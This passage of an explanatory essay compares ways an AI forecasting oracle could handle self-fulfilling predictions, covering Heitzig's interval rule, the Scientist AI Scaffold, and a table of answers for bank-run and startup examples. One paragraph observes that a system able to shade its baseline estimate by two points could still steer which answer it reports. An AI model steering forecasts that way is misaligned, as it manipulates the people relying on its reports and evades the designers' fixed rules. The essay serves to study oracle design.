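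Extending the interval to the nearest stable answer can give the wrong interval. Suppose the startup's baseline were 70%. The nearest stable answer would be 90%, so the interval would run from 70% to 90%. A founder who read this and settled on 70% would have a 67% chance of success, which is outside the interval. Repeated correction from 70% leads down to 10%, so the correct interval runs from 10% to 70%.

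Heitzig presents his rule as a possible way for the Scaffold in the Scientist AI design to break ties, although that Scaffold publishes one answer and his rule produces a set. His approach has a similar division of labour, in which a network predicts how people would react to each possible report and a separate search finds the set. Developers can still train the network with an ordinary proper score, provided no training signal passes back through the search.

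### Which choices remain

The bank example shows how much these methods' answers to the same question can differ. The table gives each method's answer for two baseline chances of a run, assuming that readers' reactions to intervals meet Heitzig's second condition.

| Method | Baseline of 40% | Baseline of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the quadratic score | 100% | 100% |
| Retrain repeatedly from the baseline | 10% | 90% |
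| Choose the correct answer with the least harm | 10% | 10% |
| Report the smallest interval | 10% to 40% | 70% to 90% |
| Report the even-handed interval | 10% to 90% | 10% to 90% |

When the baseline chance of a run is 70%, retraining makes a run more likely, while choosing the least harmful answer cuts the chance to 10% with an equally accurate forecast. This is a strong argument for letting values influence the choice. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as harm, which oracles were supposed to make unnecessary. An audited Scaffold at least lets people see which preference the designers built in.

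Heitzig's rule avoids ranking outcomes, but its answer depends heavily on the baseline. Repeated correction would lead down to 10% if the startup's baseline were 79%, but up to 90% if it were 81%. Under the conditions of the theorem, the answer would be "10% to 79%" with the lower baseline and "81% to 90%" with the higher one. A system that could shade its estimate of the baseline by two points could therefore still choose between these answers.

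The designers also have to decide which kinds of set to allow, and whether to choose the smallest set or the even-handed one. Heitzig calls this last choice a real modelling decision and leaves open which option is better. Fixing the rule in advance stops the system from deciding case by case, but the choice of rule still affects the outcome. In the startup example, the founder has a 22% chance under one version and a 41% chance under the other.

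Although "10% to 90%" could describe almost any startup, the even-handed interval would be useful mainly for showing the founder that success depends heavily on what people expect. If she and her investors all settled on 90%, they would make it true, and they, rather than the oracle, would have made the choice. But if she plans for 90% while they prepare for 10%, the definition doesn't guarantee that the outcome will match either expectation.

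Both the Scaffold and Heitzig's search also depend on estimates that nobody can check directly. To choose a forecast of 10% over 90% for a bank, the Scaffold needs an estimate of what would happen if it published 90%, but it then never publishes 90%. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because people can observe the outcome only of the report the oracle makes. Experience with similar banks would help only if somebody had published the alarming forecasts that the system is meant to avoid.
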